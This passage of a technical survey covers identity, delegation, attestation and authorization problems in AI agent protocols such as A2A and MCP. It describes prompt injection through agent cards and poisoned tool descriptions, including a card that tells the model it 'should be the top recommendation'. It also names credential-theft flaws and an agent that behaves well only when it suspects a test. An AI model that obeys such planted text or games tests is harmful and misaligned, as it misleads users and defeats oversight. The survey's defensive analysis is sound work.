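Step 4 is a larger difficulty because it assumes one server that all the companies trust. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft on applying existing standards to agents, recommends an extra exchange when B and C rely on different servers. B gets a signed grant from the server on its own side and exchanges it at C's server for a token that C accepts. C's server must already trust the server that signed the grant, which is realistic for two companies with a contract but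 harder when B found C a few seconds ago. A variant of this method avoids asking the user to log in again, but it needs a login provider that every server trusts, so companies mostly use it internally.

Transaction tokens address a smaller part of the problem. C may consist of dozens of internal programs. If they pass B's access token around, a thief who finds it in a log or crash report could start a new payment for a larger amount. C can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token that fixes the user, the amount and a transaction number, so nobody can use it for a different payment. In the draft of March 2, 2026, which appears in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, transaction tokens carry this information within a single trusted domain. C has to exchange the transaction token for another access token before calling anyone outside its own systems.

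### Making a copied credential useless

An audience restriction limits a token to one service. If C receives a token meant for C, C cannot use it to impersonate the user at an airline, because the airline will see that the token was meant for another service. The restriction doesn't stop B from copying the bank credential in the earlier example and using it at the bank, where it is valid.

Stopping B requires a sender-constrained token, which works only for the holder of a particular private key. In one such scheme, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the bank puts a fingerprint of C's public key into the token. With every request, C sends the token and a short proof that covers the request's address, type and time and is signed with C's private key. B can relay the token to C but cannot use it, because B does not have C's private key.

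The bank can choose C's key only if it knows that C is the intended user. DPoP therefore depends on the repair in the previous section. If the login request arrives without a sender, the bank may tie the credential to B's key by mistake, and DPoP will then protect the attacker's copy. DPoP also doesn't stop B from misusing a token that legitimately belongs to B. If B is allowed to charge up to $700 and charges $700 for a $300 ticket, the proof is still valid.

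### Handing on less authority

B should also be unable to pass on more authority than it received. This property is called delegation monotonicity. Let P(x) be the set of actions that x may take for the user. If x delegates a set D to another agent, then D ⊆ P(x), meaning that every action in D is also in P(x). For the trip this gives:

P(C) ⊆ P(B) ⊆ P(A) ⊆ P(user)

Suppose the user lets A spend up to $700 on a flight, so P(A) contains the purchase of any flight at $700 or less. A then lets B spend up to $650. If B tries to let C spend up to $660, the check fails because P(C) would contain a $655 purchase that is not in P(B). The user would have allowed that purchase, but B can only pass on authority that A gave it.

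With token exchange, a server can make this check at every handover. Some token formats let an agent narrow a token offline, without contacting any server. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, are the best-known example:

1. The bank writes "spend up to $700", uses a secret key to compute a short code from this line, and gives A the line and the code.
2. A adds "flights only". It computes a new code from the added line, with the bank's code as the key, and sends B both lines and only the new code.
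3. B adds "up to $650", computes another code in the same way and sends the result to C.
4. When C presents the token, the bank repeats the whole calculation with its secret key. If the final code matches, the bank enforces every line.

C cannot delete "flights only", because it would need the code that A kept, and nobody can feasibly compute an earlier code from a later one. The bank doesn't need to know about B or C in advance, which suits agents that meet at short notice. But a plain macaroon works for whoever holds it and does not show who added which line. Newer designs use public-key signatures to address these problems. Work on agents continues, and on September 5 Rafael Asor used an IETF mailing list to announce a revised individual draft on verifiable narrowing for chains of agents.

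Even when each handover correctly narrows an agent's permissions, the combined permissions can exceed the original limit. If A asks two booking agents to try to book the same flight and gives each of them $650, both handovers pass the check, yet together the agents can spend $1,300 against a $700 budget. A party that sees both purchases, such as the bank, has to keep a running total.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), which proposes an authorization system for agents, rejects a strict subset rule, under which an agent may pass on only the permissions it received. Its example is a flight-booking service that calls a payment processor to charge a card. Neither the user nor the first agent could perform that operation themselves, so the rule would block an ordinary purchase. Justin Richer made a similar point at the IETF session in July, saying that narrowing is often an expansion of rights within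 a limited scope.

The objection is correct for permissions as services usually define them, but it can be met by treating two kinds of authority separately. B has its own right to submit charges to C, under its contract with C. The right to spend the user's money comes from the user and should only shrink as agents pass it along. C should require both. Someone must still work out whether "book a flight for up to $700", in A's vocabulary, covers "charge this card $640", in C's, because comparing permissions as sets doesn't translate between the two vocabularies.

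The difficulty is much greater with an instruction such as "book a suitable hotel", because it is not a set of permissions. A might translate it into a room in Manhattan on given dates for at most $300 a night. These limits would allow a $290 room above a nightclub and forbid a $310 room that the user would have preferred. Every step in the chain below A can satisfy D ⊆ P(x), but P(A) is only A's guess at what the user wanted. If a prompt injection influenced that guess, every later check enforces the attacker's limits. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent to turn its goal into a list of required permissions before requesting access, but their draft leaves the method out of scope.

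### Fifteen minutes after "stop"

Revoking authority before it expires gets harder with every handover. Many services check a token's signature and expiry date but don't check with the issuer that it is still valid. This is fast, but it means a service can keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

Suppose tokens last five minutes. At 12:00 A receives one, and moments later the user changes her mind and tells A's service to stop. If the news reaches nobody else, and each agent exchanges its token just before it expires, the result depends on how the server sets the new expiry time:

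| Token held by | If every token gets a fresh five minutes | If no token may outlast its parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12:05 | 12:05 |
| B | almost 12:10 | 12:05 |
| C | almost 12:15 | 12:05 |

If each hop issues a new token with a full five-minute lifetime, three hops can result in almost 15 minutes of exposure. In general, n hops with token lifetime L can result in up to n × L of exposure, but requiring each token to expire no later than its parent limits this to L. With one-hour tokens, this cap would reduce the maximum exposure over three hops from three hours to one.

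Hardt adopts the cap in AAuth, where access tokens last at most an hour and a token that B obtains using A's token cannot outlast A's. AAuth also supports active revocation. The server that issued the tokens records which came from which, so it can follow the chain and notify the services concerned. But AAuth recommends, and does not require, that the server follow the chain to later agents, and a service without an address for these notices keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. Where access must end immediately, Hardt recommends shorter lifetimes over relying on notices. Kasselman and colleagues would use existing standards for sending security alerts between companies, and they require recipients to stop using revoked access without undue delay.

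The cap makes long jobs awkward. If B watches fares overnight, A's token expires long before B wants to buy, and B has to wait until A contacts it with a new one. Under AAuth, if the earlier token expires while a request is still pending, the request ends and B must start over. Longer-lived tokens would avoid this but would keep working longer after the user says stop. A chain is also hard to shut down if one of its agents has disappeared, a case Pamela Dingle raised at the July IETF session. None of these measures refunds money that C has already charged.

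### Extending OAuth or replacing it

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Okta and three other companies, see an agent as a workload like any other program, so in their view it needs a SPIFFE or WIMSE identity, an OAuth token and the exchanges described above. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by one of the draft's authors, argues that the field has "an assembly gap" rather than a shortage of standards, since new proposals for agents keep reinventing token formats that already work at enormous scale. Participants at an informal IETF meeting of about 100 people in March 2026 similarly agreed to reuse OAuth and WIMSE as much as possible. They also listed the loss of security context between agents as a gap, and disagreed about whether an agent's identity should resemble a program's or a person's.

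Hardt answers that OAuth was designed for applications whose developers registered them in advance with each service. An OAuth client has no identity apart from that registration, and its tokens usually work for anyone who holds them. But agents discover services while they work and need new approvals partway through a task. Extensions to OAuth already address part of this criticism. DPoP ties tokens to keys, and a newer mechanism lets an application publish its details at a web address, where servers can look them up without registration. Hardt calls DPoP the right choice for existing OAuth systems.

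OAuth has no place for the user's purpose. AAuth records it in a mission, a description in ordinary language of what the agent is supposed to achieve. The draft's example is a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of around $5,000, with an itinerary for approval before any booking. A person server, chosen by the user to represent her to other parties, can question the agent about its proposed mission, edit the text with her and approve it. The server stores the text and computes a fingerprint from it that appears in later tokens, so nobody can substitute a different text afterward. Changes of plan go into a log, leaving the original text unchanged.

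When B needs access to C, it sends the user's person server the token that A presented. The server checks that the token was meant for B, compares the request with the mission and everything that has happened so far, and then allows the request, refuses it or asks the user. Because the server handles every hop, it can identify which agent is requesting access to which service. A2A loses this information on the way back to the user.

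However, AAuth does not pass the chain on to C. Earlier versions of the draft had nested actor claims, but Hardt removed them. He argues that C can already identify B from its signature, that C has no relationship with A and cannot evaluate it, and that the list would reveal which tools a person uses. Lotfi and colleagues propose the opposite fix, in which every participant can verify the chain. Hardt's approach is better for privacy, and it serves the user well when she has to approve something. But in a dispute, C has to rely on the person server's account, and C cannot tell when a series of fraudulent charges all began with the same agent. The person server also becomes a very attractive target, since it sees all of a user's missions and the services her agents visit.

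The mission does not solve the hotel problem, but it makes someone responsible for it. Hardt notes that software can check whether an agent has permission to read a file, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. He cites two earlier attempts at a common language for permissions that did not spread because companies could not agree on what the terms meant. AAuth leaves the decision to the user or to a system that she or her organization appoints, which may be another AI agent. A user who gets 20 questions per trip will stop reading them, and an AI supervisor has to rely on justifications written by the agent it supervises, even though that agent may have been misled. The mission's list of approved tools is only a record, because nobody outside the agent can see which tools it uses on its own machine.

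Mission-Bound OAuth may be a middle way. *Mission Architecture on AAuth* describes it as a proposal to add a lasting, governed record of the user's purpose to existing OAuth systems, and presents AAuth as a way to build the same design from scratch. It calls both early-stage. At the July IETF session, Ted Hardie warned that a token that links a request to a mission should stay separate from one that authorizes an action. Stephen Farrell doubted that anyone had yet shown how to pass such complicated authorization information around safely.

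The reuse approach has more institutional support so far. In July the WIMSE group had not yet called for adoption of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, according to the IETF's *WIMSE Welcome and Chair Updates*. By September 9 it had adopted the draft as a working-group document under a new name. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, already builds on the adopted draft's framework for platforms that run many agents per customer. AAuth, last updated on September 25, remains an individual proposal without a working group.

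Adoption of the draft by WIMSE does not fix A2A, because the draft describes how to combine existing standards and defines no new protocol. The A2A project still has to decide where in a message the chain belongs and what an agent must do when it is missing. Lotfi and colleagues want these rules in the protocol itself because if one agent fails to pass the token on, no agent after it receives the user's identity.

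## Skill claims on A2A agent cards: checking what an agent says it can do

In the trip example, A chose B because B's card advertised flight booking. Each skill on an A2A card must have an identifier, a name, a description and a list of tags, and can also include example requests and the file types it accepts. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes skills as behaviors "that the agent is likely to succeed at", but B's operator writes every field. Lotfi and colleagues found no mechanism in the protocol for checking these claims, such as a statement from an outside party or a challenge that B must answer. A signature on the card shows only who published the claims.

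A dishonest operator can therefore win sensitive work without breaking the protocol's rules. Suppose an agent advertises that it reviews medical records. A client finds the agent's card, logs in and sends confidential files. The agent copies the files and returns an invented review. Every message follows the specification, so no error occurs. Other agents may then rely on the invented review.

The wording of a card also affects which agent gets a task. A2A does not define what skills mean, as Ghumare points out, so clients usually match tasks to agents by asking a language model or by using routing rules written by their developers. If a model chooses the agent, its input includes text written by the card's author.

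### 310 cards on the public web

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) searched 36.1 million web domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones. Two people labeled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card promoted a crypto agent called Einstein and included the instruction that it "should be the top recommendation". Nobody tested the agents, so the labels depend only on the text of the cards. A card with a plainly worded but false claim that its agent can book flights would probably be labeled benign, so the survey can't show how common false skill claims are.

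The same researchers built SecCard, which checks a card before a client uses it. It verifies the card's format and uses fixed rules to look for warning signs such as disguised characters. A separate language model, with no tools or memory, then judges the text. To test this judge, they altered each of 60 benign cards in ten different ways, producing 600 manipulated cards. The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of these and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals.

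It did less well on the 310 real cards, where it caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. Performance also depended heavily on the choice of model. On 260 artificial cards, detection rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models. None of the tests included an attacker who kept rewriting a card until it passed.

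### A card that points to its own key

The header of a card's signature contains an identifier for the signer's public key and may also contain the web address of a key list. The specification lets clients fetch the key using these two values or take it from a store of trusted keys. Whoever makes the card chooses both values. A fraudster could publish a card in an airline's name, sign it and give the address of their own key list. A client that fetched the key from that address would find the signature valid without having checked whether the key belongs to the airline.

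In practice, developers decide which keys to accept. In AG2's toolkit, the verifier passes the identifier and the address to a lookup function that the developer supplies. That function may return only keys from an approved list, or it may fetch whatever the card points to.

A client can close part of the gap by requiring the key list to be on the domain of the company it means to deal with. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a stricter method for agents in one company's systems. The signature includes a chain of certificates, which the verifier checks against authorities it trusts. The verifier also reads the signer's SPIFFE identity from the certificate, so it can reject a card that another program has copied. Red Hat notes that this method would not detect a card that someone altered in the build system before the genuine program signed it.

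### Tool descriptions that change after approval

MCP has a similar weakness, because the model reads each server's tool descriptions to decide which tool to call. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning, in which a description contains instructions that the model follows but the user doesn't normally see. In another demonstration, a server offered a harmless tool, then changed its description after the user had approved the tool.

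Pinning addresses the second problem. The host stores a hash of the approved description and asks the user again if the hash no longer matches. Invariant Labs included this check in a scanner released later that month. The protocol itself still lets a server update its tool list during a session, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues identified this as a way to inject instructions as recently as November 2026. Pinning doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start, or if a remote server's code changes while the description stays the same.

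*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks more than an agent's description. Just before the agent runs, the monitor compares the agent's model, its tools and a hash of its standing instructions with approved versions, and blocks the agent from starting if anything differs. The monitor does not produce a signed report that another company could verify, and it does not recheck agents that receive the request later.

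### AttestMCP and its measured cost

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, propose AttestMCP, an extension that works alongside existing MCP servers. It has four main parts:

- Certificates. A platform vendor signs a certificate listing the MCP features that a server may use, such as offering tools or asking the host's model to generate text.
- Message authentication. Each message includes a code that ties its content to the server, along with the time and a nonce. The client rejects repeated messages and any older than 30 seconds.
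- Origin labels. The client marks text that came from a server, so that the host can distinguish it from the user's own words.
- Isolation. The host asks the user before data from one server influences a call to another.

The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message when the client had to validate a new certificate, and 2.4 milliseconds afterward. The steps listed in the paper add up to only 4.6 and 0.7 milliseconds, respectively, so it is unclear where the rest comes from. Both medians are small compared with the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds that the paper gives for a model's response time.

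Across 847 attack scenarios, AttestMCP reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. The experiments used models from 2024, including GPT-4o, so current models may give quite different rates. They also tested all of AttestMCP's parts together, so the contribution of the certificates is unknown.

The result for attacks that spread between servers is hard to interpret. By default, AttestMCP asks the user about transfers between servers, and the paper reports that these attacks then succeeded 8.7% of the time. But a separate comparison of isolation settings gives 31.7% when the host asks the user, and 8.7% only when the host blocks all transfers, which also reduces completed tasks from 94.2% to 61.8%. AttestMCP's other protections may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't test this. It also assumes that users read each request carefully, while acknowledging that many will click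 "Allow" out of habit.

The "capabilities" that AttestMCP certifies are protocol permissions. A certificate can show that a server is allowed to offer tools, but not that its flight search works. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that a certified server can still return malicious content.

### What could back up a skill claim

A client that wants more than B's own word could ask for any of the following:

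| Evidence | What it proves | Whom the client must trust | What makes it stale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed skill attestation | An outside party vouched for the skill on a certain date | The attester | A change to the model, instructions or tools |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine secure processor loaded particular software | The chip maker and whoever approved the software | An update, or a newly discovered flaw in the chip |
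| Live test tasks | The agent handled those tasks at that time | Whoever wrote the tests and kept them secret | A change to the agent or to services it relies on |

Lotfi and colleagues propose adding signed attestations to A2A. An attester, perhaps a testing company, signs a statement that ties a skill to the agent's identity, its signing key and a validity period. The client takes the attester's key from its own settings and ignores any key address on the card. For sensitive tasks, the client must find a valid attestation before it sends any data. The researchers checked this repair and two others with formal models.

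The proposed statement does not identify the software that the attester examined. B's operator could switch to a cheaper model the next day and keep using the attestation until it expires. Adding a hash of the tested software would solve this, but B would then need a new attestation after every edit to its instructions. It is also unclear who would do the testing. If B's operator pays for it, the attester has a reason to be lenient.

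Registries could help clients find attestations and learn when an attester has withdrawn one. A2A has no standard registry, so several groups have proposed designs. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), each agent has a trust card with certificate fingerprints, references to public logs, a current status and a trust level. The search service removes expired, revoked and untrusted agents before it returns results. *TessIndex* (2026) would store tamper-resistant receipts from checks of claimed abilities, and *InterSAGE* (2026) represents skills as signed credentials. All of these designs depend on someone testing the agent's skills well.

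A software inventory lists an agent's components and their versions. It is mainly useful when someone discovers a flaw in a component, because clients can then find the agents that contain it. But the operator usually writes the inventory, so a client still needs evidence that the agent is running the listed software.

### Measuring the running software

Hardware attestation can provide that evidence. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which for A and B would go like this:

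1. Measurement. As B's program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code and configuration.
2. Challenge. A sends a nonce, so that B cannot reuse an old answer.
3. Quote. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce. Its signing key has a certificate from the manufacturer.
4. Comparison. A checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with a reference value for software that it trusts.

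This can reveal problems that a login cannot. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent may have a valid SPIFFE identity and still run a compromised model. But A needs a meaningful reference value to compare the hash with. For open-source software, A's developers can read the code and compute the hash themselves. If B's code is secret, they have to rely on an auditor, because a matching hash shows only that the code is the same as before.

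The measurement may also leave out the most important parts, such as the agent itself or the model it uses. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses hardware attestation to prove that a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's activity, ran. The hardware measures the guardrail when it starts, but not the developer's agent, which loads later. If B sends its prompts to a model on another company's servers, measuring B's machine does not show which model answered. *AI Identity* (2026) treats proof that a particular model produced a particular output as a separate problem with its own methods.

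A signed quote can also cover an agent's outcome. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which the quote included a hash of the outcome, and verification failed when the researchers substituted a different one. The experiment used a software imitation of a security chip and an artificial outcome, so it shows that the procedure can work but does not test the security of real hardware.

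### Testing the agent directly

Test tasks are the most direct evidence of skill. A registry might send B booking requests with known correct answers, preferably mixed in with real work. Rare failures take many tests to find. If B mishandles 1% of bookings at random, it has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests in a set of 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the registry would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

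Even those numbers hold only if the tests resemble real tasks and B doesn't recognize them. A dishonest agent could work carefully when it suspects a test and carelessly otherwise. Flight booking is also hard to test covertly, because the tester has to buy real tickets or use a practice system that B may be able to identify.

### Same software, different behavior

Suppose B passes hardware attestation and completes 200 test bookings correctly, each time starting with an empty memory. In March a customer tells B to use the airport closest to Midtown Manhattan, and B mistakenly saves this as a rule for everyone. In April another customer asks for a flight to New York in time to catch a separate flight out of JFK. B follows its saved rule and books her into LaGuardia, and she misses her connection. B's measurement is the same as on the day of the tests. Nobody attacked it, and both the attestation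 and the test results were accurate.

The main unsolved problem with attesting agents is that a hash identifies the software an agent runs, but the agent's behavior also depends on its inputs, its memory and the partly random way the model picks each word (sampling). The hardware could hash B's memory too, but A would have no reference value to compare it with. Software has a reference value because somebody examined a fixed version of it, and nobody can examine every state of a memory that changes with each customer.

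Sampling also makes it hard to check a result by running the task again, since the same request can produce a different answer. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* leaves open what its method establishes when answers vary in this way. At best, an attestation quote shows that an answer came from a particular run. That is useful in a dispute, but it doesn't show that the answer was sensible.

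Attesting a simpler program that limits what the model can do may be more practical. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, describes Omega, which checks each tool call against written policies inside a trusted execution environment. A rule such as "arrive at JFK" would have blocked B's booking whatever B's memory contained. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which deals with agents on supercomputers, instead attests whether an agent's observed actions fit constraints derived from its authorized job. This would be harder between companies that use A2A, because A cannot see B's actions. Both approaches also require someone to turn the user's wishes into rules, and "book a suitable hotel" is no easier to turn into a rule here than it was for delegated permissions.

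### Where hardware protection is still missing

Forough and colleagues find that the evidence for confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it, is strongest for single calls to a model. Speed does not seem to be the main obstacle, since the protection reduced throughput by 4% to 8% in benchmarks on NVIDIA's H100 chips, although researchers have tested it less with very large models or with many agents sharing a chip.

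Protection for an agent's long-term memory is much less developed. Someone who controls the machine may be able to restore an old copy of B's memory without changing the software, so B would still pass attestation. If the old copy predates B's last purchase, B could spend the same budget again. Hardware can also leak information through timing and patterns of memory access, and few researchers have studied how much these leaks reveal about language models.

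Delegation chains are another gap. If agent A has checked B's quote and B has checked C's, the user still doesn't know whether to trust C, because that depends on what B checked, how recently, and whether anyone authorized B to vouch for other agents. According to the survey, no existing scheme handles these questions together with revocation.

MCP and A2A also have no standard way to request or return a hardware quote. The survey's comparison table lists AttestMCP as hardware-backed, but Maloyan and Namiot describe only certificates and message codes, and the survey's discussion treats combining AttestMCP with hardware attestation as future work. Until a standard exists, A and B have to arrange the exchange in advance, which is little help when A has just found B's card.

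## MCP's authorization rules: getting from a specification to secure software

The first version of MCP, dated November 5, 2024, had no authorization framework. The project has since published four revisions, which gradually set out how an agent should log in to a tool. Deployed software only partly follows these rules, sometimes because a rule is optional and sometimes because a developer left out a check.

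### Five versions in under two years

According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelogs, the March 26, 2025 revision added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, an updated form of OAuth 2.0. The June 18 revision classified MCP servers as resource servers, which accept tokens, and required them to tell clients which authorization server issues those tokens. It also required clients to state which MCP server each token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain a token meant for another.

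This arrangement did not match how companies were building their servers. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes MCP servers that sit in front of a company's existing login system. Such a server acts as the authorization server for the agent but connects to the login system as a single client for all users. Some servers did not tie an approval to the session of the user who gave it, so an attacker could take over a victim's account after the victim clicked one link. Obsidian reported these flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors had fixed them by late September.

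The November 25 revision let clients find login servers through OpenID Connect, a common login standard built on OAuth, and request further permissions as needed. It also introduced tiers for software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. The tiers set requirements for features and maintenance, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

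The revision of July 28, 2026 is the largest so far. It made MCP stateless, so a server no longer has to store information about a client between requests. Previously, the two sides opened a session, and each later request carried the session's identifier. Now each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. The main reason for the change was to let large services spread requests across their machines with ordinary web equipment (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

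Removing sessions also removes a source of security mistakes. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-52869*, the official Python SDK had accepted any request that carried a known session identifier, even if the token belonged to somebody else. But a server that needs to remember something now gives the client a handle, a short string that the client returns with later requests. A server that accepts a handle without checking who sent it makes the same mistake as the SDK. Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that handles appear in the model's conversation, where a prompt injection could read or replace them.

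The July changes to authorization mostly concern the issuer, the authorization server's official name. Duende Software (2026) explains that a client can confuse one authorization server with another if it uses several and an attacker controls one. Most web applications use only one authorization server, but an MCP client may meet a new one with every MCP server it connects to. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists two remedies. Authorization servers should include their name in the reply after a login, and clients must check the name if it is there. Clients must also store each credential with its issuer's name and never use it with another issuer.

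Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* considers all the new login rules worth adopting, but notes that they only improve how a client authenticates to a server. The specification still does not cover agent identity, delegation or auditing.

### Servers that ask for no login

Model Context Protocol (2025) makes authorization optional in its November 2025 text, so a server can follow the specification without asking anyone to log in. The specification says that servers supporting authorization over the web "should" follow its authorization rules, which is weaker than "must".

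A scan reported in early 2026 found 1,862 MCP servers without authentication. Kale cites a newer count by Censys, a company that maps the public internet, of 12,520 exposed MCP services in late April. The two counts can't be compared directly, because Censys included every service that anyone could reach, whether or not it required a login. A server that reads a customer database needs a login, though a weather service may not. Neither count includes servers on private networks.

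### A login server that nobody checked

The flaw that the Python SDK's maintainers disclosed in September 2026 affected clients that did log in. Logging in to an MCP server normally works like this:

1. The client contacts the MCP server, which asks for a token and names an authorization server.
2. The client downloads that authorization server's metadata, a document with its issuer name and the web addresses for logging in and obtaining tokens.
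3. The client sends its credentials to the token address and receives a token.

The official MCP Python SDK did not always check that the metadata came from the expected issuer, and an older fallback path for finding the login server bypassed the check. A malicious MCP server could therefore make the client send its credentials to an attacker. The security company Cycode found the flaw and showed in a test that the attacker could then obtain a valid token from the real login service (The Hacker News, *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials*, 2026).

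The flaw affects versions 1.9.1 through 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 through 2.1.1, and is fixed in 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 respectively. The official advisory rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 for programs that log in by themselves and 6.5 where a person has to start the login. That person would see the genuine login page, so being careful would not help them notice the problem.

Three separate checks are relevant here:

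| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The metadata names the issuer that the client looked up | Metadata that borrows a real service's name | An attacker's login server that uses its own name |
| The client uses a credential only with its issuer | A secret about to go to the wrong login server | Secrets whose issuer nobody recorded |
| The reply after a login names the same issuer | A login at one server that the client would complete at another | Logins without a person, and servers that omit their name |

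The second check requires more than an upgrade for programs that log in by themselves. A developer gives such a program a secret in advance, and nothing in the secret shows which service issued it, so the developer has to add the issuer's name to the program. Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*, in the SDK's documentation, states that the name will become mandatory in version 3.0. Until then, a program without it uses whichever authorization server it is led to. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default.

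The missing check was public knowledge months before the fix. In *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, Belt describes reporting it to Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate because a public proposal to make issuer checks mandatory already existed. The July revision included a version of that proposal. On July 31, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* listed that release as the only client in its comparison that checked the issuer after a login. The listing was accurate, but version 2.0.0 was still vulnerable because it did not fully enforce the other checks in the table. The fixes came in September.

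The official TypeScript SDK had a related problem. On October 20 its maintainers published five advisories. Cornelißen (2026), in *MCP-SDK*, found that for three of them, installing the update changes nothing until developers also edit their own code or settings. In one of these three, a server accepted tokens that the login service had issued for other services. The SDK now has a check for this, but it is off by default and takes two changes to turn on. If a developer makes only the first change, the server rejects every request.

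Leaving a new check off by default avoids breaking working applications, which is a reasonable concern for the maintainer of an SDK with millions of users. But it also makes a version number poor evidence of security, because a company could keep all its MCP software up to date and still be vulnerable to both problems.

### Retiring an old path

At least two old methods in the Python SDK lacked a protection that newer methods had. One was the fallback path, and another was a deprecated way to connect over WebSocket, a web technology for long-lived connections. The SDK's newer connection methods let a server restrict which websites may connect, but GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* records that the WebSocket method lacked this control. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026) rates the flaw 7.6.

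Old methods can remain available for years. The July revision gives deprecated features at least 12 months before removal. A newer method of sending messages replaced HTTP+SSE in March 2025, yet Zuplo found that version 2.0.0 of the Python SDK still supported HTTP+SSE 16 months later. Removing an old method too early is also risky, because a company that depends on it may keep running an old SDK with all of that version's flaws.

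A client can't easily tell an old, honest server from a malicious one that pretends to be old. If the client accepts weaker rules from old servers, an attacker can choose the weaker rules. TLS defends against an outsider who tries to make two machines use an outdated version, but those defenses don't help when one of the machines is the attacker.

A client could remember that a server has supported the newer rules and refuse to fall back to the older ones. This doesn't protect the first connection to a server, and agents often connect to servers they haven't used before. The client could also refuse to send valuable credentials over any older path, but someone would have to decide which credentials are valuable. A research project could measure how many servers still need each path and what would break without it. Without that data, 12 months is a guess at how long people need to switch.

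### Who gives permission to start a program

An MCP host can also start a server on its own machine by running a command from its configuration. The host and server then exchange messages through standard input and output (STDIO). The authorization rules do not cover these servers, which get their credentials from the machine they run on.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security called this launch method a design flaw. Its researchers had found the problem in GPT Researcher, an application that let users supply the command to start their own MCP server. The machine hosting the application would run any command users supplied, even if no MCP server started. The researchers traced this behavior to the official SDK and found it in other products. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they ran commands on six live services belonging to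 companies with paying customers, and their reports led to ten entries in the public list of vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *'This is not a traditional coding error'* lists the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs as affected.

Anthropic replied that this was expected behavior and not a valid vulnerability, since changing the configuration file "requires explicit user permission". It later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO, but left developers responsible for securing their own applications. OX answered that tens of thousands of developers, most of whom aren't security specialists, can't each be expected to find and fix the same danger.

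On a personal computer, Anthropic's argument is mostly right. The feature exists to start programs, and the SDK cannot check whether a command is a good idea. The argument doesn't fit a web application such as GPT Researcher, where a visitor supplies the command without the machine owner's approval. There, the developer makes the immediate mistake by passing a stranger's text to a function that runs commands. But when many teams make the same mistake, a safer default is worth having. For example, the SDK could reject any command that isn't on the developer's list. OX's estimate that up to 200,000 servers are at risk is much weaker evidence than its tests of six services.

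Permission also tends to cover less than it seems to. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports on a server that the network security company Corelight had set to run one fixed release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages because its launcher downloaded current versions each time it rebuilt the environment. Of the 69 packages, 23 changed, including the cryptography library, so an administrator who approved the server in the first week had not approved all the code that ran in the fifth.

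Corelight found that the recommended installation methods for 23 of the 35 MCP servers it reviewed fetch packages from a public registry in this way. It then froze five servers completely, and none of them changed over two weeks and 457 launches. But frozen servers miss security fixes, so someone has to review and update them.

Belt found a simpler gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which recorded approved servers only by name. If the command behind a name changed, the agent did not request approval again. Anthropic considered this outside the threats it defends against, perhaps because someone who can edit the configuration already has access to the user's files. This boundary is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the user has approved the command that runs.

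### Breaking a rule and falling short of a standard

OX and Anthropic disagreed partly because no rule in MCP settles the question. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) try to clarify such disputes by separating what a specification requires from what they think it should require. They examine MCP, A2A and three less widely used protocols: ANP for negotiation, ACP-Cap for communication between agents, and ACP-Client, which connects programming agents to code editors.

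They first divide an agent protocol into six layers: transport security, message format, sessions, identity and trust, the meaning of operations together with the user's consent, and auditing. In a comparison of four protocols, only transport security was complete in all of them. They then set out 11 principles:

| Principle | What must always be true |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | No agent acts without a verified identity |
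| Capability attestation | A list of tools or skills is cryptographically tied to the agent that declares it |
| Delegation monotonicity | No agent passes on more authority than it has |
| Prompt integrity | Outside text cannot change an agent's standing instructions |
| Consent | Sensitive operations wait for the user's approval |
| Audit completeness | Every operation leaves a record |
| Fail-secure defaults | Errors lead to the most restrictive outcome |
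| Credential integrity | Credentials end when their session closes |
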